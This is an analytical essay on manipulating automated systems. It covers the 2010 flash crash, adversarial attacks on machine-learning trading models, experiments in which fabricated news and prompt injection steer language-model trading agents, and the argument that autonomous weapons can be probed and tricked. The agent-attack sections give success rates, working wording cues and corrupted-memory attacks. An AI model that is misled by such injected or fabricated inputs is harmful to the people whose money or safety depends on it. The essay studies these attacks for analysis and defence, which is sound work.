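If algorithms had passed a limit that afternoon, their trading should have changed. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses CFTC records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which made it possible to look for such a change.

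They used the first three days to identify intermediaries, meaning accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. They labelled the most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers, then compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second.

High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. When they were net buyers in one second, the price usually rose in the next, which suggests that they were profiting from slower traders' outdated quotes. This pattern did not change during the crash. Market Makers normally bought as the price fell and sold as it rose, but the relationship between their holdings and the price changed during the crash.

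Neither group could absorb much of a large sale. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45. Slides for an earlier version of the research, *The Flash Crash: The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market*, report that other, opportunistic traders took on the imbalance, but only after a huge drop in price.

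The High Frequency Traders' steady behaviour is evidence against a hidden limit in their programs. It is weaker evidence on whether they reacted to fake orders, because the data cover trades but not the orders firms posted or withdrew. The comparison days also included spoofing. LaBerta's statement records that Sarao ran his program for more than three hours on 4 May and more than four on 5 May. Algorithms that responded to it the same way every day would look unchanged on 6 May.

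The Market Makers' behaviour is more consistent with some kind of limit. But a cap on losses or holdings would explain the change at least as well as a rule about imbalance, and the falling price alone could have triggered either.

### The cancelled orders

Sarao's program cancelled its orders about a minute before the steep fall began, so their direct pressure cannot explain it.

The sell orders he entered by hand were probably too brief to fill the gap. Across the 12 days in the CFTC's complaint, he entered almost 80% of such orders while the program was running, and typically cancelled them within two seconds.

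A delayed effect, with buyers staying away even after he cancelled his orders, could have left the market short of bids by 2:40, but it does not explain the next five minutes. At 2:40 the visible part of the book held bids for slightly more than 3,600 contracts. By 2:45:28, according to the regulators' report quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, fewer than 1,050 remained. Most of the bids left at 2:40 disappeared after the program's orders had gone, while Waddell & Reed was selling.

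Heavy selling from another source could easily have outweighed a rebound of a tick or so after 2:40, so Sarao's defenders cannot treat the lack of one as proof that his orders had no effect. The early switch-off rules out one mechanism, but it does not show that nobody had reacted to his orders earlier in the afternoon.

### Broken links between markets

A large seller of E-minis can normally reach buyers outside Chicago. If selling pushes the futures below the price of the underlying shares in New York, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, in effect passing the sale on to buyers of shares. Menkveld (2017) explains that when this arbitrage weakens, the seller has only local buyers to rely on. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer what they call "suggestive evidence" that a breakdown in arbitrage contributed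 to the crash. According to INSEAD Knowledge, their research also found that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were the first to crash.

Aldrich and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, to about 2:44:27. By then the E-mini had already lost about 3%, so the breakdown cannot have started the crash. It better explains the last plunge before the halt.

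Orders for SPY on Nasdaq kept responding to E-mini price changes within about eight milliseconds until the trading halt, so a communication failure was probably not the cause. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that too few arbitrageurs still had the money to trade, because the one-way fall had left them with large positions they could not unwind.

From about 2:42:45, some off-exchange SPY trades also appeared in the public record late and without a warning label, so old prices alternated with current ones. Aldrich and colleagues counted 878 quarter-seconds on 6 May in which the highest and lowest reported prices were more than 50 cents apart, and no more than one on any other day in their sample. They left open whether some algorithms stopped trading because the data looked unreliable, or the reports were late simply because trading was so fast.

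These explanations address how a sharp fall becomes a crash, and they apply whether or not a spoofer was active beforehand. The fake orders were all in the E-mini.

### Did algorithms react to the fake orders?

The market probably did react to deep sell orders, though the average reaction was small. Sarao's skill at choosing his moments could explain some of the price pattern around his own sessions, but not the slight effect that Aldrich and colleagues found. They were trying to refute the government's account of the crash, and they estimated the effect from all traders' deep sell orders in a sample that excluded 6 May. Part of that effect could arise because order imbalances reflect what informed traders already know, as Pulido and colleagues propose.

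Algorithms did much of the trading, so some of them were very likely among those reacting. The evidence does not identify which ones or distinguish them from human traders watching the same screens. With account-level order records, an investigator could check whether particular accounts withdrew bids each time Sarao switched the program on and restored them when he switched it off. Neither Hendershott's published figures nor the later studies include that test.

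### Did the reaction cause the crash?

The data make it unlikely that the market would have held up without Sarao. His orders had too small an effect on average, and his program's orders were out of the market before the steep fall began. A very large real sale was under way throughout. His long session that afternoon may still have lowered the price somewhat and discouraged some buyers, leaving the market a little weaker when Waddell & Reed's algorithm began to sell. Nobody has measured such a contribution, and the case for it depends on reactions that no one has observed.

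Even if a hidden limit was involved, the crash would be a poor example of behavioural hacking, because the technique relies on reactions that the attacker can predict. Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen that his orders would lead to a crash, even if it would not have happened without them. From long practice, he could predict only a move of about a tick.

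## Experiments on traders built with machine learning

Timber Hill's programmers could have stated the rule that two Norwegian day traders exploited. The owner of a trading program built with machine learning usually can't state its rule, because the program derives it from past data and stores it as thousands or millions of numerical weights. An outsider will also find the rule harder to spot by watching a screen. But attackers don't need to understand the rule if they can find out which changes to the input alter the output.

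Researchers call an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misjudges it an adversarial example. The simplest kind of learned rule shows why such inputs exist. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, adds up the results,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and predicts a price rise if s is positive. An attacker who shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises s, increases s by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With 6,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 and shifts of 0.001, the increase is 0.06. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change s by less than 0.001. In a neural network the effect of one input depends on the others, but anyone who has the model can compute it for a given case.

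An outsider without access to a trading model can train a substitute on the same public data, find inputs that mislead the substitute, and try them on the real model. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns.

*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) tested the approach in a simulated market. The attacker saw only the anonymous order book, trained a stand-in model to predict the next price move and placed small orders designed to mislead it. The target was a market maker that adjusted its quotes to order-book imbalance. Its average profit fell to 67% of the normal level, but a trader who placed similar orders at random cut it to 71%, so most of the damage did not depend on the attacker's model. The attacker also lost money on average.

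### Fake orders and altered prices

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021, first released in 2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested fake orders on models trained with real Nasdaq data. They trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network for each of three companies, Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model received a minute of order-book history and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds. The history consisted of 6,000 numbers, one for each hundredth of a second. Each number was the average price of the waiting orders, weighted by their size, so adding an order to the book shifted it.

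The first attacker was unrealistically well informed, since it knew the model, the correct answer and everything that would happen during the minute. Its fake orders cut one network's accuracy on Ford stock from 36.6% to 7.2%. The average attack needed about $24,000 of capital and added 0.4% to the volume in the order book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered the same network's accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Because few of the fake orders traded, the attacker lost less than a dollar per attack on average, before fees.

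In a more realistic test by Goldblum and colleagues, the attacker prepared one fixed sequence of orders from historical data and used it on later data without knowing what the market would do. For Ford stock, this turned a correct prediction into the wrong one the attacker wanted between 9.5% and 40% of the time, with orders that made up about 1% of the order book. The highest rate came from orders prepared on one kind of network and used against the other, so the attacker did not need to know the target's design.

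The targeted models predicted poorly, with accuracy of 34% to 37%, when guessing would have achieved 33%. Even profitable models may beat guessing by only a few points, but many of the correct predictions here were probably so close that a small change could reverse them. The attacks also barely worked on Nvidia, whose shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford. Each extra Nvidia share uses more of an attacker's limited budget, so the attacker can adjust the average only in coarse steps.

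This attack is behavioural hacking because the attacker only places orders. But the researchers added the orders to recorded data, so other traders could not respond, and the models made predictions but did not trade on them. The experiment therefore provides no estimate of what an attacker could earn.

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021, first released in 2020) altered the price data itself. Their attacker either intercepted the data on its way from a broker to a trading program or controlled the broker's feed. The targets were three neural networks that used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The networks were correct about two-thirds of the time, much more often than the order-book models.

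The attacker used 120 past samples to prepare a single pattern of small changes, then added it to later prices. The changes averaged 0.02% of the share price, or less than four cents on a $141 share. In the test data, prices rose half the time, but with the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size altered how often the networks predicted a rise by no more than about two percentage points. The pattern was least effective in a week of February 2018 that included several sharp market falls.

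For IBM and Apple shares, a pattern prepared on one network also controlled 93% to 95% of another network's predictions. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that all three networks used the same code to prepare the data, so the result may not extend to a rival firm's independently built system.

This is a false-data attack, because the altered prices never existed in the market. The success rate is higher because an attacker who controls the feed can set each number exactly, while someone placing orders can only nudge it and risks having to trade. The attacker needs no trading capital but must break into a data connection or corrupt a broker, and a trader who compared two feeds could notice the discrepancy.

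### Programs that read the news

False news moved a real market on 23 April 2013, when hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

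The tweet is evidence that one false message can briefly move the whole US stock market, but not that programs did most of the selling. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved. The hackers also relied on conventional hacking to gain the credibility of a major news agency.

Language models have since made it much easier to build a trader that reads the news. An AI agent here is a program that passes market data and text to a language model and carries out the trade the model selects. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own agents to a separate trading account. The agent can use only the money in that account, and the customer is notified of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. But the agent can place orders without the customer approving each one, and Robinhood states that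 it does not supervise or audit these agents.

Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also introduced agent services. By July, US lawmakers were questioning the Securities and Exchange Commission about the safety of trading by agents (Finder, *Is agentic trading safe?*, 2026). In September, Robinhood announced its own agents for millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

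### Invented news and injected instructions

Wang and Saxena tested what someone who can only post public text could do to such an agent. Their main target used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, with instructions to follow price trends. It received prices, technical indicators and news about one of 15 US stocks and chose to buy, sell or hold. The researchers recorded its choice, added a fabricated item to the news and asked again. They measured the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack changed the decision. The whole study covered about 10,000 decisions.

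Invented information changed the agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 trials. For comparison, the researchers tested prompt injection, which means inserting text that contains new instructions for the agent. It succeeded in 14% of 3,000 trials. A quarter of those trials were attempts to misuse tools that the agent did not have, and excluding them raises the success rate to 16%. When the researchers repeated the question 150 times without any fake item, the decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the result.

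The gap probably arose because the agent had been told to trade on news. A report of a scandal is evidence it was meant to use, while an order to ignore its instructions conflicts with that task. Specific claims worked best, at 79%, and vague remarks about market mood worked worst, at 51%. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision in every trial on all 15 stocks.

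Any change in the decision or order size counted as a success, but the changes were not random. In another 990 trials, which used fake reports modelled on real market events, 87% of the successful trials produced the exact action the report was meant to encourage.

Success also depended heavily on what the agent would otherwise have done. Invented technical indicators worked in 91% of trials when it had been about to hold, but in only 12% when it had been about to buy. The test's design may explain part of that difference, since the example Wang and Saxena print is favourable to the stock and gives an agent already planning to buy no reason to change its decision.

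The wording of a report could matter more than its content. Removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the report of the arrest cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. This suggests the agent was responding to signs of credibility that anybody can imitate. But the result comes from one claim about one stock, with five trials for each wording. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of language models that forecast events from news, in which the claimed publisher made no difference. The drop to zero is good evidence that wording can decide the outcome, but not that it usually does.

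The agent had little way to check these stories, because it had no tools for looking things up and nothing in its news feed contradicted the fake report. Adding as many as 240 other headlines did not weaken the attack on the three stocks tested, but those headlines were general economic news. Outside the experiment, a report of an arrest would soon attract denials or confirmation, and an agent that could search the web might find them.

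### Results by model and by team

In most of the study, including the trials behind the 62% figure, the fake item was labelled as adversarial. The researchers tested four models on three stocks, with and without the label, using the 12 reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. Each figure below comes from 108 trials.

| Model | Success with the label | Success as an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
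| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune until the researchers removed the label from the fake item and moved it to the top of the news. A real attacker would not label a fake, so the second column is more relevant. Its results also suggest that the 62% figure may be too low for news that blends in.

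Larger models resisted the attacks better, though unevenly. In a separate test with five strong attacks on five stocks, the success rate was 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against the larger GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Wang and Saxena conclude that reasoning is not a defence. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the two invented scandals succeeded in 100% of trials against GPT-4o-mini, 93% against GPT-4o and only 43% against GPT-5. The scandals never changed GPT-5's decision on the two stocks it had not planned to trade.

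None of the six models in the study was among the strongest available when the study appeared in October 2026. The researchers chose mostly cheap, fast models because news loses its trading value within minutes and customers want to keep costs down. The results are therefore more informative about cheap agents than about the best ones.

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents, so the researchers also compared three ways of organising a team. In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader. In a star, three analysts report separately to a coordinator, who briefs the trader. In a debate, three analysts exchange views for two rounds and the trader reads the whole discussion. Language models played every role, and the researchers ran 200 trials of each arrangement on eight stocks.

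| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Chain | 31% |
| Star | 10% |
| Debate | 84% |

The false story still appeared in the analysts' or coordinator's output in every trial. In the chain and the star, the trader received it in a cautious summary, but in the debate, the analysts repeated it to one another until it looked like a shared conclusion. Adding agents therefore helped only when one of them was assigned to weigh the others' reports.

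A cautious team might also ignore true news. In a test without an attack, Wang and Saxena found that the star traded about as often as the single agent, but only one of the eight stocks prompted a trade. The comparison therefore does not show how the star would respond to true news of an arrest.

The attacks affected the agent's trades more predictably than its balance, so an attacker could not be sure of causing a loss. The researchers simulated two months of trading on six stocks, with $10,000 in the account and another $10,000 of borrowing. Each fake report drove the agent to trade about $16,000 of shares, but a single report hardly changed the final balance. Repeated good news left the victim $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mainly because one of the stocks, Micron, rose sharply. Repeated bad news cost the victim $309.

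These are mainly false-data attacks, because the events never happened. Like spoofing, they provoke a predictable reaction from outside the system. But unlike an invented arrest, a spoof order is real, because anyone can accept it.

### Attackers with more access

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave their attacker access to the agent's own systems. They ran agents with $5,000 each through a month of historical prices for about 100 large Nasdaq companies. One type of agent chose its own tools and sequence of steps, while the other followed a fixed procedure. The researchers corrupted one part of the system at a time. The table gives the month's return with no attack and under each of three of these attacks.

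| What the attacker corrupted | Agent choosing its own steps | Agent following a fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Its instructions | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Its stored trading history | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| The report of what it currently held | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

The 61% loss happened because the false report always showed that the agent owned a certain stock. The agent kept selling shares it no longer had, which created a growing bet that the price would fall, but it rose. The other agent received a report that it owned none of the stock, so it kept buying and made money from the same rise. As in Wang and Saxena's simulation, whether the victim gained or lost depended on how the market moved.

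The attacks in the table tamper with the operator's system from inside, so they are closer to ordinary hacking than to behavioural hacking. Yan and colleagues also ran two tests that fit the definition of a false-data attack. In one, invented news cut the return from 11.6% to 5.3% for the agent that chose its own steps. In the other, a counterfeit data service reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash buying them. Each return covers one month, so differences of a few percentage points could be luck. The 61% loss is too large to be luck, but it required an attacker who could already change what the agent saw of its own account.

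In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied an attack program that learned from the trading agent it targeted. The program made small changes to real news stories, such as altering a figure or reversing what an event implied for the price. After each round, it received the agent's returns and a record of which kinds of change had affected the agent's decisions. It could also edit the agent's instructions to encourage a bias such as overconfidence.

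Over 60 days of Bitcoin data from spring 2023, this changed 26.67% of the agent's decisions, equivalent to 16 days. Without the edited instructions, the rate was 23.33%, or 14 days. Most of the effect therefore came from the false news, though an outsider would not normally get such detailed feedback on it either. Giving the agent a summary of recent price history reduced the rate to 18.33%, or 11 days. These differences are small enough that a longer test could change them.

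The attacks again did little to reduce returns. The agent earned 23.5% without interference and 22.3% under the full attack. Three rival methods of producing fake news changed fewer decisions, and the agent earned more under them than it did without interference.

The AutoRedTrader attack consists mainly of false data, with some hacking of the agent's instructions. Its 27% rate is not directly comparable with the 62% for Wang and Saxena's attack, because Liu and colleagues required their fake stories to stay close to real ones and tested them on an agent that had a memory and traded a different asset.

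A test closer to behavioural hacking would let an opponent learn from its own dealings with an agent, without access to the agent's news or code. *Profit Is the Red Team* proposes such a test for structured economic dealings. The opponent learns to maximise its profit using only the numerical outcome as feedback. This closely resembles what Larsen and Veiby did to Timber Hill, and a trader on an exchange would have the same feedback.

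### From one fooled agent to a moved market

All the experiments on news-reading agents fooled one trading system at a time. Wang and Saxena argue that a single post could push thousands of agents into the same trade within seconds and perhaps start a crash, but they did not measure this. The argument holds only if many agents react alike, they control enough money to move prices and nobody stops them in time.

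The researchers' results count against the first assumption. The average success rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. In another test, changing the agent's instructions from aggressive to conservative lowered the average success rate from 70% to 28%. All four models in the labelling test were vulnerable, but they were following the same trading instructions. Real customers will write different instructions, read different sources and own different shares. However, standard products could make agents more alike, and Robinhood's own agents run on models from only two companies.

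The sums would have to be large. If each agent traded $16,000, 250,000 of them would have to sell to match Waddell & Reed's $4 billion futures sale on the day of the flash crash. Far fewer agents could disturb a small company's shares. Wang and Saxena leave open how many agents an attack would need. Their simulated agent traded at historical prices, which its orders could not move. In a real market, a sudden fall would attract some buyers and frighten off others, and the balance between them would determine how far the price fell.

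The third assumption is more realistic. An agent can place an order before its owner has read the notification, and the 2013 tweet caused its damage within three minutes. Robinhood's agents preview orders "when appropriate" if a customer asks for a trade, but previews do not help a customer who has told an agent to trade unattended. A limit on the size of each order would apply even when nobody is watching.

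To profit, whoever posts the false report would also have to trade before the agents or take the other side of their orders. Wang and Saxena assumed an attacker with no capital or brokerage account, so they did not test whether the scheme would be profitable.

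## The argument from markets to autonomous weapons

Someone who misleads a trading program still has to turn its reaction into money, but an enemy who misleads a weapon may gain as soon as it fires at the wrong target or wastes ammunition on empty sky. Scharre wrote about the safety of autonomous weapons, not their legality. He assumed that such a weapon would work properly under most conditions, and asked how its failures would differ from those of a weapon that waits for a person to approve each target.

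When he wrote in 2016, very few autonomous weapons existed. Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, a talk Scharre gave two years later, describes one, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can circle for up to two and a half hours, searching hundreds of kilometres for enemy radars and attacking those it finds. Autonomy has since become more central to US military planning. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In September the secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

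### Scharre's premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Armed forces face opponents who look for weaknesses in their equipment.
2. An opponent who can predict how a system will react can exploit the reaction.
3. Identical systems share the same weaknesses, so they can all fail together.
4. Machines act so fast that people have little time to intervene.

If all four hold, an enemy could turn a force's weapons against its own side, or make them start a fight their commanders did not want. Scharre called the worst case "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces. *Subverting Skynet* (2022) similarly concludes that enemies could disable autonomous weapons or turn them against their makers by exploiting flaws in complex systems.

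Armed forces look for such weaknesses. A Pentagon official named Kramer told a special operations conference, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform" (Breaking Defense, 2019). *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises US forces to look for uses of AI that take advantage of deception, among other things. The computer scientist David Brumley calls attacks on an opponent's algorithms "counter-autonomy" and, in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), compares them to poker, where "you play the opponent".

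Predictability is more awkward, because the owner of a weapon wants it. Scharre himself argues that people control an autonomous system partly by knowing how it will behave and where it will fail. An enemy who knows this too can exploit the system, so the owner's safety depends on keeping the details secret. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which defend against aircraft and missiles, follow fixed if-then rules that engineers can trace. Systems built with machine learning are not reliably predictable in conditions that differ from their training.

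The experiments on trading networks showed that an attacker can find inputs that mislead a network without being able to state the network's rule. Machine learning could leave a weapon's owner less sure of what it will do without making the weapon any harder for an enemy to hack.

Identical weapons can all fail at once. Suppose a force has 100 weapons, each with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target in some unusual situation. If the faults are independent, one weapon goes wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more do so is less than one in ten million. If all 100 share the same fault, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that they all go wrong together. An enemy who can create the unusual situation at will doesn't have to wait for that 1% chance. The assumption of a shared fault fits armies better than markets, since rival trading firms write their own programs while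 an army may buy thousands of copies of one weapon.

*Army of None* illustrates the danger of speed with a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital. A faulty program made more than a thousand trades a second, and the firm had not installed a switch to turn it off. The program lost the firm $460 million in the 45 minutes its engineers took to stop it. They knew almost at once that something was wrong, so having people on watch was not enough.

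The argument does not depend on what caused the flash crash. Scharre used the crash mainly to illustrate the danger of fast automated systems competing with one another. He quoted the CFTC's head of enforcement, who called Sarao's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the order imbalance. His own judgement was more cautious: "It is also possible that behavioral hacking of the algorithms was a factor." In *Army of None* he called it "overly simplistic" to blame Sarao alone. His caution was justified, since the market data make it unlikely that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. The Timber Hill case supports the argument better, because outsiders did steer a particular program in that case.

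### A gun that follows a fixed rule

Many armed forces already have defences that could, in principle, react like Timber Hill's program. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre described guns that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. A person normally decides when the guns fire. But an attack may come too fast for that, so they also have an automatic mode that shoots at anything with a certain altitude, speed and radar signature. At least 30 countries use systems with such modes.

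A cruder ship's gun might fire on any object that moves faster than a set speed on a heading that would bring it close to the ship, without checking anything else. An enemy could attack it in the same four steps used against a trading program.

The enemy first probes the gun by sending cheap drones towards the ship at different speeds and headings, and recording which ones it shoots at. Inferring the rule may not take many drones. If the speed limit is between 100 and 500 metres a second, and the enemy always tests the middle of the remaining range, four flights will narrow it to a range of 25 metres a second. Finding the limits on heading would take a few more.

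Any harmless object that meets the rule can then act as the trigger. A stream of fast, unarmed drones could empty the gun's magazine before the real attack. A more ambitious enemy could try to make a friendly or neutral aircraft meet the rule, perhaps by chasing it towards the ship. The enemy benefits if the gun runs out of ammunition, destroys one of its own side's aircraft or drags a neutral country into the conflict.

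This is behavioural hacking rather than a false-data attack, because the objects are real and the gun measures their speed and heading correctly. A false-data attack might feed the gun's radar an echo from a nonexistent aircraft.

The example also shows that an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon only if the trigger is easier to produce than the real threat. If the gun fired only on objects that were hard to imitate, the enemy might know the rule perfectly and still be unable to exploit it.

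### How far a war resembles a market

Probing is the least realistic step in the example. Traders can probe an exchange anonymously and at almost no cost. A drone that draws fire is lost, its flight path may reveal who launched it, and the ship's crew know that somebody is testing their defences. They can change the limits before the enemy uses what it has learned. Scharre also says that ships do not sail with the automatic mode on in peacetime. Probes before a war would therefore mostly reveal how the crew react, not how the program does.

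However, an enemy can probe another copy of the weapon it plans to attack. Israel has transferred the Harpy to Turkey, China, India and South Korea, and China has reportedly reverse-engineered its own version. Anyone who owns a copy can test it in private as often as they like. An enemy could also capture one. In 2011 the United States lost control of a stealth drone over Afghanistan, and it appeared on Iranian television a few days later, largely intact. The resources needed for probing probably rule out amateurs like the two Norwegian day traders, but not a government with an intelligence service and several years to prepare.

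Markets are also more orderly than battlefields. Every order on an exchange arrives in the same format and obeys the same rules, so an algorithm's reaction on one day is likely to recur the next. Weather, damage and unfamiliar equipment make a battlefield less regular. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI depends on institutions that create orderly conditions, and that armed forces are more likely to use it where such conditions exist. If so, they will tend to put autonomous systems where an enemy can best predict their behaviour.

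Markets also have authorities that can intervene. After the flash crash, exchanges and the brokerage regulator cancelled tens of thousands of trades, some of which had gone through at a penny or at $100,000 a share. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and nobody outside a war can order both sides to stop. Scharre drew this contrast in 2016 and repeated it in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018).

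Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a substitute in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. Treaties would require every military AI system to include a circuit breaker, which would pause or scale back attacks on all sides if some measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants, rose too quickly. They concede that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause. An automatic pause would also be predictable, so a side that was losing, or that needed an hour to move its forces, could trigger it on purpose.

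The law discourages deception in markets much more than in war. Spoofing is a crime even if it fails, while the laws of war expressly allow ruses. Article 37 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading them to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust.

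Sending unarmed drones to empty the imaginary gun's magazine would be a ruse. Luring the gun into shooting down an airliner would fall under separate rules that protect civilians. Painting a red cross on a truck so that an autonomous weapon holds its fire, and then attacking from the truck, would look like perfidy. People decided that the weapon should spare ambulances because the law requires it, and this answers a lawyer who might object that a machine cannot trust anyone and so nobody can betray it. The defence in the Ethereum case made a similar argument, that code cannot be honest or dishonest.

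The comparison with markets understates the danger because someone attacking a weapon may not need to make a profit. Traders have to recover the cost of every attempt, and much of the evidence from markets concerns how hard that is. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, fake news reliably changed what a trading agent did, but it sometimes left the victim richer. Even then, the attack would have served a saboteur who only wanted the agent to behave erratically.

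An enemy can gain if the owner merely stops trusting the weapon. Scharre recalls in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that US forces effectively stopped using the Patriot missile system for the rest of the 2003 invasion of Iraq after it shot down two friendly aircraft. No enemy had tricked the system, but an enemy able to cause such an accident would have had good reason to do so.

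### Flash war

A "flash war" is a conflict that automated systems start or widen by reacting to one another faster than people can stop them. The phrase appears in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an essay from 2015 whose main example of a feedback loop is a book about fly genetics on Amazon. One seller's program priced the book at 0.9983 times a rival's price. The rival's program then set its own price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each full round multiplied the price by

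0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

or an increase of about 27%. At one round a day, a price of $100 would pass $23 million in less than two months. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93.

Neither seller was trying to deceive the other, and both programs did what their owners had told them to. A flash war in this sense is an accident, and belongs with the unforeseen interactions on Scharre's list of dangers, not with behavioural hacking. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes the same distinction in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), which lists machine-learning systems that are "easily fooled or subverted" as one danger and the automation of escalation as another.

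Someone could also start such a loop on purpose. Michael Eisen, the biologist who discovered the Amazon prices, noted the potential for "chaos and mischief". Heather Roff, a researcher interviewed for *Army of None*, described autonomous patrols on both sides of the India-Pakistan border, each permitted to escalate in self-defence and linked to other systems. A third party who wanted a war would only need to provoke one of them.

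Some rules of this kind are public. After a Chinese drone flew over disputed islands in the East China Sea in 2013, Japan announced that it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, and China replied that it would treat this as an act of war. People would carry out both threats, so there is time to reconsider. If programs carried them out, a single drone of uncertain origin might start a war.

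Measures to prevent accidents can also make manipulation easier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on an agreement about incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about military systems that use machine learning. Rivals who understand each other's systems are less likely to set them off by mistake but better able to do so deliberately, so the amount of detail the agreement covers would matter a good deal.

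The main objection to the idea of a flash war is that physical weapons move much more slowly than trades. Bradford Tousley, then a director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that trading was a "great analogy" for military automation but that its speed did not carry over. He said a hypersonic missile might fly 700 miles in 20 minutes, and "it doesn't take 20 milliseconds".

Scharre now accepts much of this. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he estimated that an exchange of missiles might take several hours and a ground invasion at least several days. He thought that war too fast for people to manage might be 30 or 40 years away, and acknowledged that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars. But he still worried that machines could cause an incident that political leaders would find hard to de-escalate.

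This objection weakens the case for a flash war more than the case for behavioural hacking. A flash war needs a long chain of reactions, and each missile's flight time gives people a chance to interrupt the chain. An attacker has to fool the imaginary gun only for the few seconds it takes to fire.

Tousley made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where harm can happen in milliseconds. The Defense One essay describes a hypothetical case in which two countries' network defences automatically attack the source of any intrusion. Each counterattack provokes another, and whichever side stops first leaves itself exposed. *Army of None* adds that attackers often work through computers hijacked from unsuspecting owners. An attacker could therefore choose whom the defence strikes by choosing whose computers to use. In 2018 Scharre knew of no public example of fully automated retaliation.

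Later writers have questioned how likely the worst outcomes are. The 2026 AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon". Horowitz (2026) expects the danger to vary between countries, because a state that is more confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack is less likely to adopt AI in ways that encourage escalation at machine speed. Both arguments concern what governments choose to build, so they do not show that a system, once built, would resist manipulation.

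### Petrov and the value of a human check

Scharre's main evidence that people resist such attacks is a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, was required to report the attack to his superiors. He had only minutes to decide, but he told them the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

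Petrov relied on knowledge from outside the system. He knew it was new and did not fully trust it. He also thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He checked with the crews of ground radars, who saw nothing coming. Scharre argues that an automated system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

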